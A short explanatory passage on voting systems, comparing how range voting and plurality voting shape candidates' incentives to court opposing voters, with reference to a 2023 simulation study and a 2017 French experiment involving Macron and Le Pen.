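Range voting gives candidates a clear reason to court voters who oppose them, because raising an opponent's score from 0 to 2 is worth as much as raising a supporter's from 8 to 10. Plurality rewards only first choices, and in the simulations in *Candidate Incentive Distributions* (2023), it gave candidates the most uneven incentives to court different voters. But courting opponents under range voting helps only if they are willing to give more than the lowest score. In the 2017 experiment, many of Macron's opponents were willing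 to do so, but very few of Le Pen's were.
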